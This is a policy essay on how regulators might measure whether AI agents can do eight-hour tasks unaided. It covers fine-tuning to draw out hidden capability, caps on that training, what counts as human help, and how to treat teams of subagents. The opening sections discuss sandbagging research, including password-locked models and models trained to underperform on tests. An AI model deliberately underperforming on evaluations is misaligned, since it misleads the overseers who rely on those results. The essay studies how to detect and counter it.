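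Training on a single demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The second team ran out of time to try this on one of them, so the researchers confirmed it afterwards. But the training also improved models beyond restoring hidden performance. A model that was not underperforming gained 10 points on a science test. One of the underperforming models gained about 35 points on hacking challenges, although its password unlocked only 13, so much of the gain was not performance the first team had hidden. Part of these gains may also be luck, because the second team kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test.

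Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) shows what can happen when testers train models on the test tasks. Most models scored nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen.

Training on different tasks avoids that, but it can miss a model that underperforms only on certain tasks. One of the two models underperformed on many tests, and training it on a demonstration from almost any of them improved its results on the rest. The other underperformed only on hacking, and demonstrations from other kinds of task barely improved its hacking results. Removing refusals didn't help either model. A regulator therefore needs training tasks that are of the same type as the test tasks but don't appear in the test.

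Later results are more mixed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with simple prompting, such as putting five worked examples in the prompt. On a general knowledge test, fine-tuning did better on three of the four models told to underperform. On two password-locked models, however, five examples in the prompt produced scores of 58% and 51%, compared with 39% and 21% for the better of two standard fine-tuning methods.

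Fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs. One model averaged 64% over five runs, with a spread of about 19 points either way. The regulation should therefore require several fine-tuning runs and state how to combine their results. Prompting sometimes works better than fine-tuning, so testers should try both.

Reinforcement learning seems a poor way to fine-tune a model that might be holding back. Jang and colleagues found that it failed to restore the performance of some models trained to underperform, while supervised fine-tuning restored it in roughly 10 to 100 steps.

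It is also hard to know when this treatment is necessary. *Propensities Please* (2026), which fine-tunes models on synthetic documents to expose those that fake good behaviour, notes that sandbagging is difficult to detect because testers may not know what the model can really do. Apollo Research, an evaluator of deceptive behaviour in AI, tried a simpler check on GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the model an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and according to OpenAI, accuracy didn't drop. This is mildly reassuring, but a model might ignore that incentive and respond to another.

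### Training on similar tasks

Once refusals and errors are removed, the remaining question is how much a model gains from practice. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out what a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget could achieve. For biology, they used specialist data and trained the model to browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, blocked websites that contained solutions, and kept professional-level challenges for the test.

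The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could use a browser. The cyber scores hardly changed. Any gain on the professional challenges was small enough to be due to chance, and the model still completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits and giving up on promising approaches, and training on a few hundred hacking puzzles did little to fix these problems.

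That result comes from one 2025 model with a simple scaffold and, as the researchers admit, a fairly small training set. More recent work on long tasks has produced much larger gains. *T1* (2026) describes a model with 122 billion parameters that its developers trained by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, some taking more than 300 turns. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 43.8% to 64.0%, close to the 66.1% the paper reports for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the training tasks came from the benchmark, so the model hadn't memorised the answers. Some of the gain may come from steadier use of the command line and some from new skill, but nobody can tell from the score alone how much came from each.

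It helps to know where the training examples came from. The model in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* rarely solved its 363 training tasks even in four attempts, so reinforcement learning had too few successes to learn from. Its developers first had to train it on 3,000 high-scoring runs by a different model, Kimi K2.6. Similarly, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, found that training brought progress on extremely hard maths problems when it rewarded partial progress towards a reference solution, but not when it rewarded only final success.

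A model that improves by training on its own successful solutions was already able to do the work some of the time. If it needs thousands of solutions from another model, the tester is probably giving it that model's skill. This rule is imperfect, because a long enough course of reinforcement learning can build new skills from a few lucky successes, but a regulator can at least check where the examples came from.

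### What developers do now

OpenAI treats hosted and open-weight models differently. For GPT-5.6, it tested "scaffolding and prompting where relevant" and warned that fine-tuning could bring out more capability. It also gave outside testers a "railfree" version of Sol, which, judging by the name, lacks the usual refusals. The testers who received both this version and the final one included METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Testing the railfree version accounts for the removal of refusals but not for training on tasks similar to those in the test.

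OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before testing its capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a proper risk assessment should include the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. The company's safety advisers concluded that the model stayed below the "High" capability level in both areas even after this training.

The distinction makes sense while the hosted model's weights stay secret. It would be a mistake if the developer sold fine-tuning access to customers, or if the law were meant to cover the risk that a state might steal the weights.

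### Outsiders will fine-tune, but they could fine-tune something else

The case for allowing training on similar tasks is that people with the weights will do it anyway, and they may soon need little expertise to do it. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent gets a small model, one chip and five hours to improve the model's score on a benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol chose training data and ran experiments better than GPT-5.5, though it couldn't yet reliably design a full training programme. If a regulator exempts an open-weight model because it fails the test as released, the exemption may be out of date within weeks.

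The objection to allowing fine-tuning is that almost any model will pass with enough training. If the threshold were 60% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model in *T1* would be exempt before its training and covered after it. A test that allowed that much training would probably cover many other open models of similar size, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them. In the extreme case, a tester allowed as much computing as the original developer used could ignore the submitted model and train a new one.

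Some people would accept that result. If a modest training run could make any open model capable of dangerous work, they would want the law to recognise it. But putting duties on one model's developer would then achieve little, because an attacker could start from another model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI partly addressed this by comparing gpt-oss with other open models, but they didn't fine-tune those models and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

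The objection seems right about unlimited training, but not about small amounts. So the law needs a cap.

### Three ways to cap the training

By a common rule of thumb, training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on $D_f$ tokens takes about $6ND_f$. If the law caps fine-tuning at a share $f$ of the original computation, then

$$6ND_f \leq f \times 6ND, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_f \leq fD.$$

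The size of the model cancels out, and the allowance depends only on how much text the developer originally used. If the law instead caps spending at $x$ dollars and each FLOP costs $p$ dollars, then

$$D_f \leq \frac{x}{6Np},$$

and a model with a hundred times as many parameters gets a hundredth of the tokens.

Suppose a large model has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a small one has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Suppose also that a dollar buys $10^{18}$ FLOP and that a demonstration of a long task is 50,000 tokens.

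| Cap | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of original computation | 20 billion tokens, costing $120,000 | 10 billion tokens, costing $600 |
| $1,000 of computing | 167 million tokens | 16.7 billion tokens |
| 500 demonstrations, each read once | 25 million tokens, costing $150 | 25 million tokens, costing $1.50 |

A cap of 0.1% is extremely generous. The 3,000 runs from Kimi K2.6 came to at most about 393 million tokens, and the cap would allow the large model fifty times as much training material and the small one twenty-five times as much. A cap set as a share of computation also ignores the quality of the data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in the original training computation would.

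A cap in dollars favours the small model, which is realistic because small models are cheaper to train. It therefore suits a law that defines capability by what a user can spend. The law would have to specify whether the cap includes the cost of the demonstrations. At the earlier wage of $100 an hour, an expert's eight-hour demonstration costs $800, so a $1,000 cap would cover only one. A tester who already had thousands of demonstrations on file could spend the full $1,000 on computing.

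A cap on demonstrations treats both models alike and comes closest to limiting how much the tester can teach. It works best for supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own examples, so the regulator would have to cap the number of attempts as well. The regulator should also supply the demonstrations. Otherwise one developer might use excellent demonstrations and another poor ones, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that poor demonstrations could hold down a model's score no matter how many the tester added.

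### Checking whether the training taught the skill

Even a small set of demonstrations might teach more than the regulator intended. The regulator can check this by giving the same training to an older model that clearly lacked the ability. Suppose the demonstrations raise the new model from 40% to 75% on eight-hour tasks and the older one from 10% to 15%. The new model probably had most of the ability already. If the older one instead jumps to 70%, the demonstrations are teaching the job and the regulator should use fewer. The comparison is imperfect because a stronger model may learn faster, but it adds little work beyond a second test.

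A reasonable rule for the eight-hour clause would have testers remove refusals and fix tool errors on every model, then train it on perhaps 50 demonstrations of similar jobs, none taken from the test. They would publish the score before and after each stage. B's few hundred examples would exceed that limit, and A would have to do more than test the model as shipped. Testers would also give open-weight models a second test, with a dollar cap set at what a likely attacker could afford. Fifty is a guess that a regulator could improve by plotting scores against the number of demonstrations for several models whose abilities it already knows.

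## What counts as acting without human help

Demonstrations are human help given before the test. People can also help while the agent is working, which the eight-hour clause addresses only by requiring the model to finish "unassisted". Tester A took that to rule out answering the agent's question about which file to edit, but Tester B did not.

### Eight kinds of help

| Help | Example | What a test should do |
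|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | The tester picks a faulty program for the agent to repair | Allow it, and give every model the same tasks |
| Breaking it into steps | "Reproduce the bug, then check the date handling" | Disqualify the run |
| Hints | "The fault isn't in the database" | Disqualify the run, or score it separately |
| Answering questions | B names the file to edit | Log the question; a real answer disqualifies the run |
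| Approving actions | An engineer agrees that a fix can go live | Log the request and approve it automatically |
| Restarting a failed run | Someone starts the agent again after it gives up | Count a new attempt |
| Selecting among outputs | Someone picks the best of five programs | Disqualify the result, unless the rules allow several attempts and an automatic verifier picks |
| Repairing the environment | Someone reboots a crashed server | Rerun the task if the tester's equipment failed; disqualify the run if the agent caused the crash |

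Under the rule behind most of these entries, help disqualifies a run if it gives the agent something it should have worked out for itself. Even help as small as B's answer can matter. Suppose a job contains ten choices like that one, the agent would guess each one right half the time, and any wrong guess ruins the job. The agent would finish about one run in a thousand alone, but could finish every run with B's answers.

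A's silence isn't ideal either, because the agent may wait for a reply until the test ends. A better scaffold would answer every question with the same message, saying that nobody is available and that the agent should use its judgement. If the instructions don't determine which file is right, the task is faulty, and the tester should rewrite it for every model.

It is harder to decide whether approvals count as human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnoses, repairs and tests a broken pipeline, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer only answers yes or no, but can contribute a lot to the result by rejecting bad fixes, or almost nothing by always agreeing. Approving every request in a sandbox shows what the agent would have done alone. Testing this way also prevents a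 developer from getting an exemption by adding an approval button to its product, which might otherwise count as "meaningful human oversight" under the state laws.

### Help written into the scaffold

A tester can help an AI a great deal without intervening during a run, by writing advice into the scaffold beforehand.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested how much such advice matters. The agent had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000. The researchers trained a small image-and-text model on the agent's choice, scored the model on eight benchmarks, and let the agent try again, for ten rounds in all. They ran Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, with five levels of guidance:

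| Guidance | What the agent had to do | Mean score | Best score | Rounds that tried a new type of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | Run the loop | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| List of strategies | Consider them if it wished | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Summaries of research papers | Consult them if useful | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| "Self-research" | Cite evidence and write a hypothesis before each change | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
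| "Adapt papers" | Pick a published method and adapt it in every round | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

For comparison, 10,000 examples chosen at random gave an average of 31.9, and the whole pool gave 37.1.

Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy scaffolds can raise performance while reducing autonomy. Their results only weakly support the claim about performance. One of the two heavy scaffolds lowered the mean score. The other raised it by 0.3 points, but scores across its sessions had a standard deviation of 0.8. Its best result was still clearly higher than any from the open prompt. Kang and colleagues did not measure autonomy, so the claim that it falls rests on their argument that an open task tests whether the agent can discover a method, while a heavily scaffolded one tests whether it can carry out and adapt a method it has been told to look for.

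That argument seems right, and the last column supports it. With an open prompt, the agent mostly adjusted the proportions of a mixture it had already found. It explored much more widely when a person wrote a rule requiring it to. A tester who counted that wider exploration as unassisted research would be crediting the model with the person's idea of how to do research.

Kang and colleagues propose that researchers report scaffold strength on a five-rung ladder: open instruction, broad prompt, skill list, executable skill card (a short recipe that the agent can follow) and scripted pipeline. This would be useful in a test report, but a law still has to specify the rung at which human help begins.

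### General and task-specific scaffolding

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, October 2026) makes a distinction that is more useful for drawing that line. It separates scaffolding that stays the same everywhere, such as a command line and a way to manage context, from scaffolding that a developer designs for one family of tasks.

Rodionov ran the same agent on games with unknown rules (ARC-AGI-3), on mazes, and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. One version changed a single instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. No person read the reports, and a script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal. The change raised the mean score on ARC-AGI-3 by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, and helped in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes. On Terminal-Bench the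 effects were small and mixed.

An agent built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent, although its scaffold contained no extra rules or solutions. Rodionov then had a script reset lost games for the general agent, whose instructions already explained when to do so. This closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap. So a person who automates one step, using only information the agent already has, can still supply part of the ability that the test is supposed to measure. The better scores also used more tokens, and Rodionov can't separate the effect of the procedures from the effect of the extra computing.

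The eight-hour clause should allow general scaffolding but treat task-specific scaffolding as help. The two can be hard to tell apart by reading them, because a developer could write an instruction that falls between "run the tests before you finish", which is general, and "run the tests in the billing folder first", which is specific. A regulator can avoid most disputes over which is which by requiring the tester to freeze the scaffold before anyone selects the tasks. Scripts the agent writes for itself during the run are its own work.

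This rule is too strict for a test of misuse, because a criminal would be willing to write a script for one bank. That test should include runs with task-specific help, scored separately.

### Four ways to count help

Suppose agents P and Q each finish a job that takes a person eight hours. P stops twelve times for approvals that take 30 seconds each. Q needs help only once, when an engineer spends two hours rewriting the central part of the program.

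| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | 12 | 1 |
| Human minutes per hour of work | 0.75 | 15 |
| Likely result with no help allowed | Success | Failure |

The number of interventions per task is the easiest figure to collect, but it is badly misleading here. Minutes of human time are a better measure, though the tester has to decide which hours to divide them by. The table uses the eight hours a person would need for the task. If P finished in 40 minutes, its six minutes of approvals would be nine minutes per hour of running time. The tester also has to decide whether watching counts. An engineer who watches for three hours and types one word has given the agent three hours of attention, and might have stepped in at any point.

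A threshold works best if it counts only success without human help, because nobody then has to judge how serious an intervention was. But this rule discards information about near misses. An agent that fails alone but passes after one small hint may be only one model release away from passing unaided.

The remaining option is to publish the success rate at each level of help. Suppose an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks alone, 50% with one hint, 65% with two and 90% with three. A 60% threshold for unaided success would exempt it, but the regulator can see that it passes 60% with two hints and might want to test its successor early. The hints have to be the same for every model, so the tester must write them in advance. More guidance doesn't always help, as the "self-research" results show.

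A legal test could use success with no help for the threshold and the hint levels for the safety margin. The clause would then need a definition along these lines:

A run is unassisted if the tester fixed the scaffold before choosing the task and if, after the first instruction, no person gives the agent information, changes its files or selects among its results.

### California's disengagement reports

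California has already tried counting interventions by law. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has long required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often they "disengaged". A car disengages when the technology fails or when safe operation requires the test driver to take "immediate manual control of the vehicle".

The companies themselves decided when safety required the driver to take over. In its first report, covering the period to November 2015, Google listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles. It said its cars also left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it didn't count. For 2018, Apple reported almost as many disengagements as miles. In July of that year it began counting "important" disengagements separately, and its cars went about 2,000 miles between those.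 Most of the difference came from the definition, with very little due to how the cars drove.

The reports also omitted help that left the car in control. Cruise's report for 2022 showed one disengagement in roughly 96,000 miles. In 2023 the company confirmed that staff remotely assisted its robotaxis every four to five miles. The two figures cover different periods and partly different cars, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation. The law didn't count this remote help, although the staff were doing what tester B did.

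Companies could also improve their figures by testing on easier roads. Worse, a test driver who wants a low count has a reason to delay taking over. In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports of more specific events, including system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

An AI regulator has two advantages over the DMV. It can give every model the same tasks, so no model gets an easier test. And everything a person sends to the agent can pass through the scaffold, which can log every message, important or not. The regulator should still ask for the raw log as well as the totals.

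### OpenAI's 46%

OpenAI has published a figure that sounds like a direct answer to the clause. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, the company estimated how often its agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for work done without human intervention:

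| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate here excludes human help only after a task has started. Researchers chose the tasks, and OpenAI warns that they may have changed what they delegate. If they have learned which jobs agents are good at, the rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. The rate also varies widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that runs and serves models.

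Counting tasks completed with help would raise the figures considerably. An earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) and published in September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that share held in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, they completed more than 26% in total. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the reports.

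The September report also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November report did the same, and a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks were uncertain, the true success rate could be from 37% to 57%. A legal test avoids this uncertainty by using tasks with a verifier.

The two October figures are enough for a rough time horizon. Using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, the curve described earlier gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. By this estimate, OpenAI's agents would complete about 30% of eight-hour tasks alone, so an eight-hour threshold at 50% would exempt them. But METR's standard method gives GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released earlier in the year, a horizon of 11.3 hours.

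Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. An extrapolation of METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for September, which is 133 times Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks over messy ones. That probably explains a large part of it, and it means that benchmark designers also give a kind of help, because somebody has removed the ambiguities, gathered the files and made sure the task is possible before the agent starts. A researcher who delegates a job in a hurry does none of this. But some of the researchers' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, so the internal figures could also understate the agents' ability.

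### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude had reached AL4 in about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any of it.

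OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of certain tasks without intervention, and Anthropic's did no work fully autonomously. These claims are compatible because OpenAI looks at what happened during individual tasks, while Anthropic rates types of work and weights them by the human hours they take. If an engineer supervises a task and never needs to step in, the task could count as unaided under OpenAI's measure but only as AL4 under Anthropic's. Claude produced Anthropic's ratings, so a regulator would want people to check a sample of them.

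### Porting Bun to Rust

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025, so its own staff were using its own model.

The port as a whole wasn't unassisted under the definition above, because a supervisor who steers the work gives the agent information. The amount of help depends on how it is measured. Suppose, using invented figures, that the engineer worked eight hours a day for a total of 88 hours, and that people would have needed 10,000 hours to do the same job. The engineer then spent about half a minute per hour of human work replaced, or 20 minutes per hour if measured against the 264 elapsed hours, which is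 nearly forty times as much.

Nobody knows whether Claude could have finished the port alone, since nobody ran it that way. But a supervised project can include much unassisted work. At 10,000 hours, the port equals 1,250 eight-hour tasks. If the engineer stepped in 200 times, and each intervention affected only one task, at least 1,050 tasks had no help. A regulator who classified the whole port as assisted, and drew no conclusion about the clause, would ignore most of the evidence. The tester could use the engineer's log to identify which tasks had help, then give the model similar tasks without supervision.

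## Whether subagents and parallel copies count as one model

In an unassisted run, no person helps the model, but other copies of it can. Tester A ran one copy, while Tester B let the model start twenty subagents and counted the whole team as one model. Some well-known tests of a "single" agent already use several copies, so A's choice may be less standard than it seems.

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon in Triframe, a scaffold that uses several copies of the model to plan, propose and rate every action, then carries out only the highest-rated one. That measurement would not count under a law that allowed only one copy. Claude Code's main agent is a simple loop, but it can start subagents at any time to search a codebase or plan its next steps.

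### What a copy is

A provider can use one loaded set of weights for many subagents, and each "copy" has its own context. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) defines a single agent as one sequential loop controlled by one instance of the model, even if that instance reviews its own work. Triframe doesn't fit that definition.

A one-copy rule has to ban separate contexts. A ban on simultaneous calls to the model would be easy to write but would achieve little, because a scaffold could collect Triframe's proposals one after another and choose the same action more slowly. The rule also needs an exception for compaction, which may use a separate call to the model.

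The rule also depends on whether the copies work together. If twenty copies each attempt the whole job and the tester keeps the best result, they are twenty attempts, and the rules on pass@k should apply. Cooperating copies divide the job or check each other's work, so a team may finish something that no copy could finish alone. A team can also combine different models, in which case a good score can't be attributed to any one of them.

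### How much a team helps

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol working alone with its "ultra" setting, which coordinates four agents by default:

| Benchmark | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (cybersecurity) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, the team failed about 28% fewer tasks than a single agent. A law with a 90% threshold on that benchmark would cover Sol in the ultra setting but exempt it when it runs as a single agent. The team also used more tokens, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens rather than from using several agents.

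*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, in three roles without changing its weights. One instance summarised the history, a second chose the next action, and a third corrected the second's code without seeing the history. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, the share of tasks completed rose from 5.4% to 8.9%. With a compressed version of the model, it rose from 3.0% to 5.9%.

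Those gains are small in absolute terms. The first is from 9 tasks to 15 out of 168, and the confidence intervals overlap. The extra roles fixed some clumsy errors, but neither version completed any of the hardest tasks with all three roles. McClendon and colleagues found that the corrector sometimes invented passwords or user names on these tasks because it couldn't see the real ones in the history.

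Kim and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. They gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same maximum number of turns in total. These are the average scores for a single agent and for a team with a coordinator:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% |
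| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 51% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% |

The relative gain on financial analysis is 81%. One agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. On PlanCraft, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Crafting an item is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

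The average effect across all the benchmarks was close to zero. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower scores once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Sol seems to contradict this, since it improved from 88.8% with a team of agents, probably partly because OpenAI let the team spend more. Sol is also newer than any model Kim and colleagues tested. Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores, so a regulator shouldn't treat 45% as a fixed limit.

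*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of multi-agent team on questions that require combining several facts. Given the same number of reasoning tokens, the single agent matched or outperformed the teams unless it used its context poorly.

### Fifteen times the tokens

Teams of agents are most useful when a single agent can't make good use of a large budget. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's account of its research product, in which a lead agent plans the work, starts three to five subagents in parallel and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test.

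Anthropic asked a single agent and a team of subagents to find all the board members of the technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Each subagent has its own context window, so the team can read far more than fits into one window of 200,000 tokens.

The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent used about 4 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent. According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. This suggests that much of the 90.2% improvement came from using more tokens, although a single agent given the same number might not have used them well.

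### A century of work in four days

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is the extreme case. It shows that a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof involved about 10,000 agents running at once, and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had run throughout, that would be

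$$10{,}000 \times 88 = 880{,}000 \text{ agent-hours},$$

or about 100 years of running time. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved some agents over from other problems partway through. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which is roughly seven months of running time.

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. With 10,000 agents, that averages 13 million tokens and 270 messages each. The illustrative reference configuration allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, so the agents' output alone would use up the token budget of 2,600 attempts.

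The run also used more than one model. OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through, used Codex to combine the groups' best ideas, and had GPT-6 Astra write the computer-checked version of the proof, which took another 17 hours. People chose which problem to give more agents and prompted those agents with the Euler result. The run would therefore not count as "unassisted" under the earlier definition, even though the agents found the proof.

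If the eight-hour clause limited clock time but not the number of copies, a developer with enough chips could run 10,000 copies at once. At the earlier speed of 50 tokens a second, they could write 14 billion tokens in eight hours, so the clause would hardly restrict that developer.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), on teams of research agents, distinguishes total work from the longest chain of work. Suppose the main agent takes $N_M$ steps and starts subagents in batches. If subagent $i$ in batch $g$ takes $N_{g,i}$ steps, and the main agent waits for each batch to finish, the total work $W$ and the longest chain $L$ are

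$$W = N_M + \sum_g \sum_i N_{g,i}, \qquad L = N_M + \sum_g \max_i N_{g,i}.$$

If the main agent takes 10 steps and starts one batch of 20 subagents that take 100 steps each, $W$ is 2,010 and $L$ is 110. A time limit restricts $L$, while a shared token budget restricts $W$.

More copies don't shorten work that has to happen in order. If a tenth of a job is like this, even 10,000 copies can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks and just under $20,000 writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The copies worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to fix. But the Linux kernel counted as one huge test, and when they reached it, they all found the same bug and overwrote each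 other's fixes. Carlini solved this by writing a new test harness that gave each copy different files to work on. Under the clause, his writing the harness would count as human help.

A regulator can reduce a team of agents' advantage in an eight-hour test by leaving out tasks that divide easily. METR counts only serial labour, so eight hours of work that twenty people could share equally isn't an eight-hour task. But a test for misuse should keep such tasks, because plenty of dangerous work divides easily, including searching a large program for flaws.

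### One copy, a shared budget, or the product's own team

A regulator could allow one copy only, any number of copies under a shared token budget, or whatever the product starts by itself. The invented scores below show how each rule would treat three models if the law required 60% success on eight-hour tasks:

| Model | One copy, 50 million tokens | Best team, 50 million tokens shared | Product's default |
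|---|---|---|---|
| F works best alone | 65% | 45% | 65% (one copy) |
| G divides work well | 50% | 62% | 70% (four copies, 50 million tokens each) |
| H needs more tokens | 50% | 48% | 66% (four copies, 50 million tokens each) |

The one-copy rule covers only F. A shared budget covers F and G, as long as the tester may also run one copy and count the better of the two scores. The product rule covers all three.

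Allowing only one copy is the simplest rule and makes models easy to compare, but it leaves out the ability to manage subagents, which developers now train directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained this skill in its model Kimi K2.5. The training rewarded the final result, the time actually saved by parallel work, and subagents that finished their jobs. Moonshot gradually removed the last two rewards so that the model wouldn't learn to start needless subagents. A developer could stay under a one-copy threshold by training its model to rely on delegation, then selling it in a product that runs teams of subagents.

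The tester would also have to check that a run meant to use one copy of the model does not start others. GPT-5.6's API lets the model start subagents within a single request, a pattern Willison describes as "now baked into the core API", so a tester who counted only requests could miss them.

A shared budget deals with this by counting every token that any copy reads or writes. The tester must check what the developer's figures include. In its multi-agent results, OpenAI counts the tokens of all the agents but measures time for the main agent only. A regulator that counted only the main agent's tokens would miss most of the work.

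This rule also has weaknesses. Twenty subagents sharing 50 million tokens equally get 2.5 million each, the cap at which AISI's strongest models managed only two-hour cyber tasks. A developer could also exhaust the budget with a deliberately wasteful scaffold. Anthropic's early research agents were wasteful by accident, starting 50 subagents for simple queries. Running more subagents doesn't reliably save time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage subagents, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The regulator should therefore let testers use their own scaffold as well as the developer's.

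The product rule is the most realistic for ordinary customers, but the developer controls the default number of subagents. It could set that number to one before the test and raise it afterwards, or sell the larger team as a separate plan. OpenAI offers ultra only on some paid plans, and it has tested teams of 16 on two of the benchmarks above. The clause would have to specify whether "the product" includes settings that a customer can switch on. The rule could also easily miss the most powerful teams, since the 10,000 agents ran on an internal model that nobody could buy.

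For the eight-hour clause, a shared budget with the option of one copy seems best. It lets a model show it can manage a team, and it doesn't cover a model just because its developer paid for a larger team. The budget still has to match the purpose of the law. Willison prices 300 billion output tokens at $15 million using GPT-6 Astra's public rates, so the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is far beyond the small firm's $50,000 but within the state's $10 million.

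### When the team mixes developers' models

Anthropic made both models in its team of research agents, so it is clear which company should be responsible for the team. Suppose instead that one company's model directs subagents that run a rival's model. Together they complete 65% of eight-hour tasks, but teams made only of the first model complete 50%, and teams made only of the second complete 45%. If the legal threshold is 60%, the mixed team exceeds it even though neither company's model does on its own.

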